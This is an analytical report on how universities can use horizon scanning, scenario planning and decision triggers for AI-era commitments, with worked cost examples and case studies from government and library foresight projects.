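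Unlike the enrolment figures, these answers show that people themselves connect their plans with AI, but they are weaker evidence about what will happen. Participation was voluntary, so worried mathematicians may have been more likely to take part. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the survey began as a small questionnaire for a letter to the organisers' own department about problems AI was causing. Romero (2026) points out in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that changes in stated odds may not match what people end up doing, and that feelings were shifting by the week.

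In the main question, people also reported only whether their chance of staying had risen or fallen, not by how much, so the headline figure is consistent with either a small or a large loss. If the roughly 187 people who reported a fall each went from a 60 per cent chance of staying to 57 per cent, the field would lose about six more of them than before, whereas a drop from 60 to 30 per cent would mean losing about 56 more.

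A one-year pause in PhD admissions is fairly easy to undo. George Washington University suspended admissions to its mathematics PhD for 2026–27 to control costs and has announced funded places for autumn 2027. The damage from a long pause would appear much later. Someone who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 and then does a three-year postdoc is ready for a permanent post in 2035, so a university that stops training mathematicians now may not notice a shortage for eight years. A department that doubts the value of its present PhD could redesign it instead. In September 2026, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard and recommended ways to do this (Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*).

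### Laboratories

In experimental science, AI may make laboratory staff and equipment more valuable. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of 637 scientists with data on how researchers use AI. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 per cent said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 per cent said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

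Suppose a project takes six months of reading, planning and analysis and six months of experiments. If AI halves the first part, the project takes nine months, and experiments account for two-thirds of the time instead of half. Doubling the speed of the experiments would then shorten the project by 33 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without AI. A university choosing between more office space for researchers and more laboratory capacity would have a stronger reason to choose the laboratory.

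Scientists also have to check AI's output. Mihai Codreanu, quoted in Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, said that 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking.

These answers fit the idea that AI is moving the bottleneck, but they don't prove it. A backlog could also grow because a laboratory lost funding or technicians. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. The bottleneck could also move again, because robots may eventually take over many experiments. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that robots mostly handle some kinds of chemistry so far, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively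 expensive. A laboratory that opens in 2030 and lasts 40 years should therefore have enough power, floor strength and open space for robots, even if it starts with ordinary benches.

### Buildings and debt

Dartmouth's computer science building shows that demand can peak before a project is finished. The college conceived the $200 million expansion in 2018 and opened it in 2022. The number of students choosing the subject peaked at 263 in 2021, according to MarketWatch, and had fallen to 212 by 2026.

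Although planners in 2018 could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT, they could have looked at how student numbers fell after the dot-com crash and asked how else the college might use the space if they fell again. The building may still not have been a mistake, because even the reduced number of computer science majors is two and a half times the roughly 85 Dartmouth had in 2013.

Teaching space faces a slower change. After a discussion among Australian experts in September 2023, Ryan Young warned in *Future Disruptions for Australian Universities* (2023) that universities would need fewer lecture theatres and more rooms for group work, which could leave many buildings underused or in need of major renovation. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement of empty seats, but a university can check it against its own attendance and room-booking data before commissioning another lecture theatre.

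Universities often borrow to build. In 2017, Oxford issued £750 million of bonds that pay 2.544 per cent interest a year and fall due in 2117. No scan can reveal what a university will look like by then. But the final repayment is a smaller burden than it sounds. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, the £750 million would be worth about £104 million in 2017 money, and £39 million invested for 100 years at 3 per cent a year would cover it.

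The interest, about £19 million a year, is a more immediate burden because Oxford must pay it whatever happens to its income. But a debt like this can be easier to reverse than a building. If investors now wanted a 5 per cent return on such a bond, its market price would be about half its face value, and Oxford could buy back some of its debt at that price if it had the cash and the bondholders were willing to sell.

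Debt is most dangerous when the same event would reduce a university's income and empty the building the debt paid for. For example, a university that borrows to build accommodation for overseas students would lose fees and be left with empty rooms if those students chose a cheap AI-based course at home.

Trustees can change how much they spend from an endowment each year and sell its listed shares within days, but money in private funds may be out of reach for a decade. A gift restricted to one subject can last longer than students' interest in that subject, so the best time to discuss broader wording is before the university accepts the money.

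### Records that must stay secret

A university may promise to keep patients' data secret for 50 years, or to protect the names of dissidents its historians have interviewed. An attacker can copy the encrypted files today and wait for a quantum computer, or a new mathematical method, that can break the encryption. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, a set of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

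The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a version of the lead-time test for this problem. It adds the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption. If the total is greater than the number of years until someone can break the old encryption, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a university starts to switch encryption in 2027 and finishes in 2034, and attackers can break the old encryption from 2042. The seven-year switch and 50 years of secrecy add up to 57 years, but there are only 15 years between 2027 and 2042. A file copied in 2033 would stay secret for nine years instead of 50. To protect every file for its full 50 years, the university would have had to finish switching by 1992.

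The university should therefore start with the records that must stay secret longest, and delete any it doesn't need. Researchers might also find weaknesses in the new encryption methods, so staff should be able to replace the encryption again without rebuilding the rest of the university's systems.

### Where scanning adds most

Scanning adds little to decisions that are easy to reverse. A university can try a new exam format, a one-year software licence or a single module, and change it if the results are poor. Decisions about the next doctoral intake are also reversible, as long as a pause doesn't become a closure. Ordinary data on attendance, applications and costs are usually a better guide to these decisions than a panel's view of the 2030s. Scanning also adds little when a university already knows enough to act, as it does with old encryption.

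A scan adds most before a university makes a commitment that will last ten years or more and would be expensive to undo, such as a permanent post, a specialised building, a large laboratory or a loan that depends on one source of income. New degrees also belong in this group because they take years to produce graduates. If a £30,000 scan might lead a university to change the design of a building and save £6 million, it needs only a 1-in-200 chance of doing so to cover its cost. If the most it could save is £50,000 on a software licence, it needs a 60 per cent chance. A university that can afford only one scan should begin with a list of the large commitments it expects to sign in the next two years.

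## How can a finding change a decision?

A scan can examine the right commitment at the right time and still have no effect on it. The people who sign a building contract may never read the scan, or they may agree with it and see nothing to do differently. Wintle and colleagues write that nobody has tested how well scanning informs policy. Its influence is hard to trace because officials combine advice from many sources without recording which advice persuaded them, and the results can take years to appear.

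### Why scans go unused

For many scans, nobody who could act on the findings is responsible for doing so. Wintle and colleagues think this may be more likely when researchers start a scan themselves than when decision-makers request one. Nobody running a university asked for the Cambridge and Columbia scan of AI and higher education. If its entry on AI learning companions reached a university, the teaching committee, the IT department and the student welfare service could each reasonably assume that one of the others would deal with it.

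A scan may also go unused because its readers have no particular decision in mind. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council used the annual conservation scans in its strategic planning, so it had a clear use for the issues they raised. An organisation without such a plan in progress may not know what to do with even a good list of 15 developments.

Even a committee with a decision to make may distrust weak signals because they conflict with evidence-based policy, as Wendy Schultz described. Her paper *The cultural contradictions of managing change* (2006) suggested that scanners could gain credibility by setting clearer rules for choosing sources and checking what they find. Researchers are still working on the problem, and ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026) summarises a recent article on when officials can treat foresight as legitimate evidence.

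Clearer rules can show that a scanner checked a report before passing it on, but a single early report is still weak evidence. A committee can avoid much of this problem by asking for less evidence when the response is cheap and easy to undo. Suppose an issue would cost a university £5 million if the university were unprepared for it. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss, it is worth taking at £50,000 when the issue has more than a 1 per cent chance of arriving, but at £2 million only when the chance is above 40 per cent, so the same early report could justify the cheaper precaution and not the more expensive one.

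### The Day Review and what followed

The British government tried to fix these problems in 2012. Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary, asked Jon Day to review horizon scanning across government. Day chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, so he was used to judging reports by their value to the reader.

In the Cabinet Office's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012), Day found that about 20 departments and agencies scanned regularly, but that scanners often set their own tasks or had little idea what their work was for. Their results were often long, poorly presented and too general to answer a specific question, and they rarely included implications for policy. Ministers and senior officials had trouble finding time for issues that might not matter for 50 years, if ever. Scans within a single department tended to have more influence,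 usually because the department had commissioned them to support a specific objective. Earlier reviews had tried to build scanning into government, without lasting success.

| Problem | Day's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Nobody senior is responsible | The Cabinet Secretary owns horizon scanning and discusses it every term with five or six permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments |
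| Scanners work without a user in mind | Scanners consult policy staff from the commissioning stage onwards |
| Findings lack implications for policy | A group of directors meets quarterly to challenge the findings and pass on the most important implications |
| Departments duplicate one another's work | A secretariat of three or four people coordinates the work and keeps a database of past scans |
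| Senior officials hear too few outside views | A non-executive director joins the Cabinet Secretary's group to challenge it |

The government accepted the recommendations in full, according to *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013), and launched a new programme in July 2013. Heywood told MPs in January 2014 that its success would depend on whether it produced "so whats" that officials could act on. If it was still changing nothing in a couple of years, he said, "we will quietly pack up and move on". The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) also records Oliver Letwin, the responsible minister, saying that the programme had the equivalent of about two full-time staff in the Cabinet Office. He wanted departments to do most of the work.

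In May 2014, the chair of the MPs' committee called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views", because its new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants. UK Parliament's *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views* (2014) also reports the MPs' complaints about weak ministerial oversight and a lack of transparency. Day had recommended an outside member to prevent the programme from merely repeating government views.

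In *Will the UK Government's new Horizon Scanning programme work?*, the School of International Futures, which trains and advises on foresight, raised a more basic objection. It argued that scanning needs a formal mechanism for changing policy, and that the programme lacked one even with the most senior officials on its main committee. Such a mechanism would be hard to create because it would challenge the authority of the officials in charge of each policy. Without it, departments would take up findings only occasionally.

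In July 2014, the government replied to the MPs with a promise of more publication and outside challenge, according to the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014). It had already merged its two central scanning teams in March, before the MPs reported. The government also cited one concrete result from a scan of resource nationalism, in which countries tighten control over their own natural resources. Directors from across government had formed a group to carry out the scan's recommendations. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014) reproduces this claim. Forming a group is only a step towards changing policy.

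Outsiders had little chance to judge the rest, because the government left out the policy recommendations, which were sensitive, when it published papers from the programme's first year. The Cabinet Office's *Horizon scanning* (2014) reports that the Cabinet Secretary's group had agreed next steps on some topics and stopped work on others. Stopping was also useful, since scanners who never drop an issue will eventually have too many to follow.

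The programme outlasted Heywood's deadline. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) described the Cabinet Secretary as still ultimately responsible for it, and the Government Office for Science was running it jointly with the Cabinet Office in 2016–17. The two still work together on foresight, now through a team in the Cabinet Office's data and analysis centre, according to the Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*. The office's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) uses Day's definition of horizon scanning and calls his recommendations influential. But Wintle and colleagues find it unclear how far departments carried them out. The programme's survival also doesn't show that it met Heywood's test. SOIF (2021) reviewed foresight in several governments and found limited evidence of its impact in any of them.

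The government's best examples predate the review. In written evidence to the MPs, it credited a 2006 study of infectious diseases with a pivotal role in a £55 million investment in new diagnostic technology. It also said that *Future Flooding*, a 2004 study, had significantly influenced the plan to protect London and the Thames estuary from floods until 2100. The government had an interest in choosing flattering cases, and the MPs thought the unit behind both studies had historically made relatively little impact on policy. Each study also covered a single subject in depth, so the two are better evidence for following up an issue than for publishing a long list of issues.

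### An oyster virus

The Australian government has used the International Biosecurity Intelligence System (IBIS) since 2006. IBIS collects news, research, blogs and social media posts about diseases of animals, plants and marine life. Software helps filter the articles, and registered users with relevant expertise promote the important ones and demote the junk. Subscribers get a daily digest, and IBIS also produces up to five intelligence briefs a week on major threats to biosecurity and trade.

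Wintle and colleagues describe how IBIS picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a farm in the UK. The farm had bought used equipment from a French farm hit by the disease. Further work with IBIS showed that other businesses closed by the virus were selling their equipment abroad. The Australian government then started requiring all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival.

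The original report that an oyster virus had been found in Britain would have been much less useful on its own. It gave Australian officials a reason to worry, but the news that infected farms were exporting their equipment identified a route they could block. The government already controlled what entered the country, and cleaning equipment was a modest response that it could drop if the danger passed, so it didn't need to know the probability of an outbreak very precisely.

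This is one success from a system that has produced many briefs, and Wintle and colleagues don't estimate how many outbreaks the rule prevented. The scan was also issue-centred, since oyster herpes was a known disease that users could search for by name. A university could follow the same steps with a known threat. If AI agents broke into another university through its library software, a university's security team would need to check whether its own library used the same product, and have the authority to disconnect it.

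### From 80 Antarctic questions to a shopping list

An exploratory scan can be followed by a project that works out what its findings require. The Antarctic scan cut about 1,000 research questions to 80, but governments couldn't tell from the questions which ships, sensors or research stations to pay for. The organisation that represents the managers of national Antarctic programmes therefore ran a second project, which translated the 80 questions into needs for technology, access, infrastructure and logistics (Rogan-Finnemore, Kennicutt and Kim, 2015, *Reaching for the Horizon*).

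The organisers surveyed the research community online about which technologies it needed most, what they would cost and how long they would take to develop. They then brought together 60 people, including scientists, policymakers and the logistics staff who would have to carry out the plans. Kennicutt, Bromwich and colleagues note in *Sustained Antarctic Research* that the project covered four of the seven challenges raised by the scan. It left out staffing, energy and long-term funding, which matter when a government decides whether to build a new research station.

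According to a chapter by Wintle and colleagues, national programmes have since used the scan and roadmap to set goals, judge past investments and guide new ones. Mahlon Kennicutt, who led the scan, co-wrote the chapter, so this account isn't independent. When he and his colleagues reviewed the science five years later, they found progress on many of the questions but warned that the scan hadn't necessarily caused it, because much of the research was already under way.

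Antarctic sea ice shifted from record highs to record lows in those five years, which researchers had not anticipated. The scan was still useful because its list included questions about what controls the ice, and researchers can prepare to study a change without knowing its direction.

A university could hold a similar second meeting about the 14 issues from the Cambridge and Columbia scan with its heads of finance, buildings and IT. They could estimate what a response to each issue would cost, how long it would take and which existing plan it would change.

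### Testing a plan against scenarios

Letwin described a simple way to use a finding, in which departments would agree on a common set of scenarios and each would check whether its current plans could cope with them. The Government Office for Science's *Global Supply Chains* (2026) similarly uses scenarios to look for weaknesses in the supply chains of British trade.

Suppose a university is considering a teaching building that would cost £60 million (all figures here are invented). If students still want to attend classes in person, demand for the building will be high and it will be worth £100 million to the university. If AI tutors take over much of the teaching, demand will be low and the building will be worth only £20 million. The university could instead build half of it for £33 million. The smaller building would be worth £50 million if demand is high and £20 million if it is low.

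| Plan (£ million) | Net value if demand is high | Net value if demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Build half | 50 − 33 = 17 | 20 − 33 = −13 |
| Build in full | 100 − 60 = 40 | 20 − 60 = −40 |

The table shows that the case for the full building depends heavily on one assumption. A cautious university might choose the plan that limits its largest possible regret. It could end up £40 million worse off than if it had built nothing by building in full when demand is low, or miss out on £40 million by building nothing when demand is high. Building half limits the largest possible regret to £23 million, the difference between £40 million and £17 million.

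This comparison treats both scenarios alike, however unlikely one of them may be. If the university thinks that high demand has a 60 per cent chance, it can calculate the expected net values:

- Build in full: 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40 = £8 million
- Build half: 0.6 × 17 − 0.4 × 13 = £5 million

The full building is now the better choice, provided the university could survive losing £40 million. But a scan could make half a building the better choice without settling what will happen. If the issue about AI tutors led the university to lower its estimated probability of high demand from 60 to 50 per cent, the full building's expected value would fall to zero and half a building's to £2 million. The two options have equal expected value at 54 per cent, so a drop of more than about six percentage points would change the decision.

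### Building half now and half later

The university may not have to choose between the two sizes today. Suppose it can build half now and add the second half later for £35 million. The delay reduces the value of the complete building to £95 million if demand is high, and the second half adds no value if demand is low. Building in two stages costs £68 million in total, compared with £60 million for building everything now.

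If demand is high, adding the second half raises the building's value from £50 million to £95 million. That £45 million gain costs £35 million, so the university is £10 million better off. If demand is low, it wastes the whole £35 million. It should therefore build the second half only if it has become much more confident that demand will be high. The break-even probability is 35 ÷ 45, or about 78 per cent.

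Suppose a signal arrives before that decision. It might be a few years of data on how students use the first half. If the signal correctly identifies demand with probability *q*, whether demand is high or low, the expected value of the staged plan is:

5 + (0.6 × *q* × 10) − (0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 35) = 20*q* − 9

The 5 is the value of half a building. The next term is the gain from correctly adding the second half, and the last is the loss from adding it by mistake.

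| Accuracy of the signal | Value of the staged plan (£ million) | Compared with building in full now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | +3 |
| 90% | 9 | +1 |
| 85% | 8 | 0 |
| 80% | 7 | −1 |
| 70% | 5 | −3 |

The staged plan beats building in full only if the signal is more than 85 per cent accurate, and it beats stopping at half a building only if the signal is more than 70 per cent accurate. Below 70 per cent, the university should ignore the signal and leave the building as it is.

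A perfect signal here improves on the best plan without a signal by only £3 million, so that is the most the university should pay for the monitoring. At 80 per cent accuracy, monitoring isn't worth paying for if the university cares only about expected value, because building in full would be better.

The kind of mistake also matters, because wrongly adding the second half costs £35 million, while wrongly leaving it out costs £10 million. If a signal is right 70 per cent of the time when demand will be high and 98 per cent of the time when it will be low, the staged plan is worth about £8.9 million. If those two figures are reversed, the plan is worth £6.7 million, although the average accuracy is the same. For this decision, the university should choose an indicator that rarely overestimates demand, even if it sometimes misses a real increase.

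Timing matters even more. If a perfect signal arrived before the university built anything, it could build in full if demand was going to be high and build nothing otherwise. This would raise the expected value from £8 million to £24 million (0.6 × £40 million). A signal that was only 80 per cent accurate would still raise it to £16 million. Both increases assume that waiting for the signal costs nothing. If an equally accurate signal arrived only after the first half was built, it would not be accurate enough to justify having built in stages.

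A scan is worth paying for only if it reaches the university while there is still a choice to make, is reliable enough to change that choice, and costs less than the improvement it brings. A finding, however interesting, has no value for this decision if the university would build the same thing without it.

A university with weak finances might still prefer to build in stages with a signal that is 80 per cent accurate. It would give up £1 million of expected value, but the chance of losing £40 million or more would fall from 40 per cent to 8 per cent, because a loss that large would happen only if demand was low and the signal was wrong.

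### Assumptions, pathways and triggers

The calculation assumes that the university knows what to watch. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for working this out, which they called assumption-based planning and originally designed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (they could fail during the plan's lifetime). For each one, they look for signposts, which are early signs that it is failing. They then choose shaping actions to help the assumption hold and hedging actions to prepare in case it fails.

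One load-bearing assumption behind the teaching building is that first-year students will keep coming to campus for most of their classes. A fall in attendance at problem classes would be a signpost. The university could shape the outcome by putting more group work and practical exercises into those classes, so that students have a reason to come. It could hedge by installing enough ventilation and power to turn the rooms into laboratories.

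The Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues extended this kind of planning to long sequences of decisions, in what they call dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough, then map which actions could follow it. For instance, a dyke may be adequate until the sea has risen by a certain amount, and some ways of raising the dyke may rule out a barrier later. Planners need to notice the sea approaching that level early enough to build the next defence, but they don't have to predict the year it will get there. The Thames estuary plan, a well-known example of this approach, leaves major choices about London's flood defences until measurements such as sea level show that they are due.

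The university may have to decide early because its response will take time. Suppose it has built the first half, and student numbers are growing each year by 4 per cent of today's total. It can cope with 15 per cent more students by lengthening the teaching day and renting rooms, so it has three years and nine months before it needs the second half. If the second half takes three years to design, approve and build, the university has to commit to it within nine months, when numbers will have risen by only 3 per cent, which is hard to tell from an ordinary good year.

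A better scan wouldn't help much here. The university could instead complete the design and get planning permission in advance, leaving only the year and a half of construction. It could then wait until numbers had risen by 9 per cent, which is much stronger evidence of lasting growth. If it never built the second half, it might waste a few million pounds on the design, but that is far less than £35 million.

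A trigger turns such a point into an obligation by setting, in advance, the level of an indicator at which a named person must act or reopen a decision. A usable trigger would be: "If student numbers are at least 9 per cent above today's level, the director of estates must bring the second half to the next meeting of the governing body." "Monitor student demand" would be too vague. The AI risk indicators listed earlier could provide similar triggers for other decisions, such as a computing contract.

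Triggers can also go off by chance. If an indicator has a 20 per cent chance of crossing its threshold in any year because of random variation, requiring two crossings in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm to 4 per cent, assuming the years are independent. But it uses up a year of lead time. A university can wait for the second reading before constructing a building whose design is ready, though probably not before responding to a break-in by AI agents.

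Letting a trigger reopen a large decision is usually safer than letting it settle the decision automatically. Student numbers might rise because a neighbouring university had closed temporarily, which would be a poor reason to spend £35 million. Agreeing on the trigger level in advance still helps, because supporters of a project can nearly always find a reason to wait for another year of data when the figures are unfavourable. A trigger does not protect against dangers that nobody has thought to measure, so the university still needs exploratory scans.

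### Mission and capability instead of prediction

Some people doubt that a university's governing body should spend much time on the future. McVitty (2026) argues in *Boards can't predict the future, but they can make sure their institution* that boards are being asked to be "more strategic" at a time when they can't know which shocks will arrive. For example, a university can't tell from a national fall in the number of school leavers how many students it will lose. She is also wary of speculation about AI, because people tend to overestimate the short-term effects of new technology and underestimate the long-term ones.

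McVitty, who edits the British higher education site Wonkhe, thinks a board that tries to be strategic under financial pressure is likely to retreat into operational details or approve a plan that everyone in the room expects events to overtake. She sees some value in the usual five-year strategy, since writing one brings people together to discuss what their university is for. But she thinks board members are better placed to judge whose needs the university serves and what any organisation needs in order to adapt. In her view, they should set a direction based on mission and capability, and leave the executive to build a business strategy around it.

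Her argument has merit. A board member who used to run a hospital may have no special insight into AI tutors, but probably knows a lot about how large organisations cope with change. A university with cash in reserve and staff who can teach several subjects will also be better prepared for shocks that no panel imagined. A university's mission can settle questions that a forecast can't, such as whether to keep a small physics department open for local students when a larger one elsewhere would be cheaper.

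But a board can't avoid making judgements about the future. When it approves a building that will last 40 years, it is betting on demand for that building, whether or not anyone discusses the odds. Adaptive planning makes the bet smaller and easier to change, without requiring anyone to predict when demand will fall. McVitty herself suggests replacing the fixed five-year cycle with scenarios over several timescales, which would leave room to respond to new information. For this to work, someone has to find that information and bring it to the board while there is still time to use it.

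The building example shows why capability and signals depend on each other. A university that builds half and keeps £35 million in reserve, but has no useful signal, should never add the second half. Its plan is worth £5 million, £3 million less than building in full at the start. If the university has a perfect signal but no money for the second half, its plan is also worth £5 million.

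## How have universities organised this work, and who should do it?

Universities and their associations have mostly looked ahead through time-limited projects. Four such projects from 2023 to 2025 differed widely in who took part and how they worked.

Young wrote his report at the Futures Hub of the Australian National University's National Security College for the panel conducting the Universities Accord, a national review of higher education. Henderson's *Cardiff University Big Conversation/Y Sgwrs Fawr* (2023) surveyed long-term trends for the university as it began work on a new strategy. *Future Universities in a Generative AI World* (2025) came out of a project by the Association of Pacific Rim Universities (APRU). In North America, the Association of Research Libraries and the Coalition for Networked Information jointly published four scenarios of research in 2035 (ARL/CNI, 2024).

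| | Who took part | Method | Output | Documented change to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Nine experts from universities, consultancies, business and research | One online roundtable, plus reading | Disruptions over the next 10 to 20 years | None |
| Henderson | One author | Desk review under the STEEP headings | Trends for the next 10 to 15 years | None |
| APRU | Academics, administrators, students and companies | 33 case studies and three workshops | Four models of a university and five prototypes | None |
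| ARL/CNI | A 13-person task force, which consulted over 300 members | Interviews, focus groups and workshops | Four scenarios, and later a toolkit | None clearly due to the scenarios |

The last column is based only on published accounts, so it may miss some of these projects' effects. None of the four projects scored and ranked a long list of issues, so they were closer to trend reviews or scenario exercises than to horizon scans.

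The Australian project was the quickest. Its experts met once, in September 2023, and included people from KPMG and Boston Consulting Group but no students. Young's clearest warning was about how universities fund research. Overseas students' fees pay for research, research improves a university's ranking, and a better ranking attracts more overseas students. A competitor that only teaches doesn't have to charge for the research. Young meant the report to help the panel test its options, so he avoided strong views on what the panel should do. That suited a panel with its own recommendations to write, but it makes any influence the report had hard to trace.

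Henderson looked for trends that were fairly certain, such as climate change and an ageing population. A strategy needs to account for such trends, but this approach leaves out most weak signals. Henderson's report contained little more than a sentence on generative AI, a year after ChatGPT's release. The report had a clear route to decision-makers because it was part of the evidence-gathering stage of Cardiff's strategy. Henderson urged universities to go beyond one-off exercises and build a lasting capacity to think about the future.

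APRU involved more people for longer. Academics discussed the case studies online in March 2024. In June, 41 academics, students and people from technology companies met in Hong Kong and sketched four kinds of university, according to APRU's *Generative AI in Higher Education Foresight Workshop Report* (2024). One taught students through research projects, one shared courses across a global network, one concentrated on face-to-face teaching, and one changed too little and declined. In August, small teams designed prototypes, such as an alliance whose members would share a few introductory courses and recognise one another's credits. A university could act on a proposal like that much more easily than on a list of trends. But the project's page, APRU's *The Future of Generative AI in Higher Education*, lists a white paper, a report and news articles as the results.

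### The library scenarios a year later

The library scenarios have the best-documented history. The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), a federal agency, gave the Association of Research Libraries a grant to introduce library leaders to the scenarios. The IMLS document *Association of Research Libraries* describes plans for a two-day national forum, a toolkit and four training workshops. The forum took place in December 2024, and *Futurescape Libraries AI Toolkit* (Webster, 2025) gives other libraries a guide to running similar exercises.

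The University of Delaware's library used the scenarios at a half-day retreat in February 2025. Hudson Vitale and Johnson report in *Anticipating Tomorrow* that the library's leaders agreed on ten priorities and three actions: train staff in AI, work with other parts of the university, and keep offering people a welcoming place to meet. Some of this was already happening; the library had been testing an AI chatbot since 2024, for instance. The retreat may have strengthened these plans, but Hudson Vitale and Johnson don't mention any decision it reversed.

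In *Strategic Implications of AI Futures for Research Libraries*, Estlund and Hudson Vitale (2026) reviewed the forum's conclusions after only 15 months, compared with 15 years for the *Horizon Report*'s review of its predictions. They added nine strategies. The forum had not fully anticipated AI agents in library systems, or the strain on library websites from bots that collect training data. They think the original strategies still hold, although advice as broad as investing in staff was very unlikely to fail.

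They also found that libraries had made more progress on training than on controlling the AI features that suppliers add to their products. They treat their findings as a lower bound because they relied mainly on public web pages, and libraries seldom publish details of contracts or security.

This evidence can't show that the scenarios caused any of the activity. Two of the examples, a task force in the Colorado State University System and a cataloguing project at Princeton, date from spring 2024, months before the forum. The best candidate for a decision that the scenarios changed is also from Colorado State, where the library campaigned against the AI terms in a publisher's contract and got them revised. Estlund and Hudson Vitale list this under one of the forum's strategies but don't claim that the forum prompted it. The main accounts of what the scenarios achieved also come from people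 who helped to create them. Estlund, the dean of the Colorado State library, sat on the task force behind the scenarios. Hudson Vitale co-led the scenario project and co-wrote the account of the Delaware retreat.

### A local unit, a shared service or outside scans

Carrigan asks whether individual universities can plausibly scan for AI themselves, or whether the work has to cover the whole sector to be feasible and sustainable. His list of coming changes suggests dividing the work between universities and the sector. One of these changes is a move to charging for AI by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. One person could track suppliers' prices for every university in a country, but only each university can find out how many tokens its researchers use, which budget pays for them and what the researchers would give up if the price doubled.

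Sharing a scan would also be cheaper. If each of the conservation scan's 26 members spends five days on it, at an assumed £400 a day, their time costs £52,000, and the £9,000 budget brings the total to £61,000. If 140 universities each ran a similar scan, they would spend about £8.5 million a year, much of it on reading the same papers. A shared scan costing £300,000, with £22,000 of local work at each university, would cost about £3.4 million.

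Most of that £3.4 million would pay for local work, but cutting it would be a false economy. ARL's application for the library grant, *Futurescape Libraries*, requested $149,885 (about £115,000) for one year to spread existing scenarios. That was nearly 13 times the conservation scan's annual budget. Even so, Estlund and Hudson Vitale found that few libraries were actively adapting national frameworks to their own circumstances.

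A shared service also needs steady funding. A British research council, which paid about £60,000 over ten scans, and a bird charity, the RSPB, have provided this for the conservation scans. The American libraries' funding has been less secure. ARL told its members that IMLS sent termination notices for four of the association's grants in April 2025. NISO's *IMLS Grants Reinstated After Federal Judge's Ruling* (2026) reports that the agency restored all its terminated grants in December 2025. A service that depends on a single grant could lose its staff halfway through a scan, so subscriptions from many universities would be safer.

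Local knowledge matters even for something as simple as the number of school leavers. Henderson expected the number of 18-year-olds in Wales to grow until 2030 and then decline steadily. Young cited a projection that the number of 17- and 18-year-olds in Australia would stay constant for at least a decade from the late 2020s. A shared entry on falling student numbers would therefore need different dates for Wales and Australia. Estlund and Hudson Vitale consider the two scenarios with less careful AI design more likely in the near term, but warn that this judgement applies to the United States and Canada. A European library that copied it could underestimate the effect of EU rules.

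If every university uses the same list, they will all miss the same things. Suppose a well-funded shared scan has a 20 per cent chance of missing an important issue, and a university's own scan has a 40 per cent chance. Among ten universities, an average of two would miss the issue if they all used the shared scan, and four would if each ran its own. But the shared scan would leave all ten unprepared one time in five, with no prepared university to learn from. Ten independent scans would all miss the issue only about 0.01 per cent of the time.

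A sector could run two shared scans, with the teams comparing lists only after voting. If each scan had a 25 per cent chance of missing a given issue and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it about 6 per cent of the time. Real scans are not independent, because scanners read much of the same news, so the actual figure would probably be higher.

Relying on outside scans costs the least, and some good material is free. The International Association of Universities' *The Value of Universities in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* introduces 26 contributions by experts advising university leaders on AI. APRU's *Digital Education Council (DEC)* describes an agreement that gives APRU's members research and briefings from another organisation. But outsiders choose the questions, and they don't know which contracts a particular university is about to sign. A university that relied entirely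 on the 2022 *Horizon Report* would have had no warning about generative AI.

For most universities, the best arrangement is probably a scan shared with other universities and a part-time coordinator on each campus. A very large university could justify its own unit, particularly if it also contributed to the shared scan. Existing associations could run the shared scan, though they may need time to agree on what to do. For example, the AI working group at IARU, an alliance of research universities, planned to spend 2026 developing its programme of work (*Artificial Intelligence Working Group*).

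### Who gains from the findings

Universities have their own interests in AI. They can earn money from partnerships with AI companies, their departments compete for posts, and some of their staff have built careers on promoting or criticising AI.

Microsoft sponsored APRU's project, and three Microsoft employees are among the listed participants. One of the report's examples, a set of chatbots at the University of Hong Kong, runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. APRU thanks the sponsor openly, and the report doesn't always favour heavy use of AI. Its imagined university that concentrates on face-to-face teaching does well while using AI sparingly. But the only research-focused university that adopts little AI goes into a long decline, and in some cases investors split off its land and buildings. A project with a different sponsor might have imagined such a university prospering. Similarly,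 Digital Science, which sells research software, sponsored the background research for the library scenarios.

Professional interests can have a similar influence without outside money. Hudson Vitale and Johnson report that Delaware's library becomes central to responsible AI oversight in all four scenarios. That may be right, but a computing department running the same exercise might well have given itself the central role. In Ontario, a task force of seven senior university leaders, most of them responsible for digital technology, urged universities to improve their AI literacy and work together. University Affairs reported this under the title *Universities urged to work together to ramp up AI adoption* (2026).

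Critics of AI may also find it hard to speak up. Estlund and Hudson Vitale support refusing to use AI for culturally sensitive collections, but they say that refusing to engage with AI at all is inconsistent with a librarian's professional responsibilities. A librarian who disagreed might hesitate to say so in a scan run by the profession's association. Delaware's library, by contrast, wants its training plan to accommodate people who are critical of AI.

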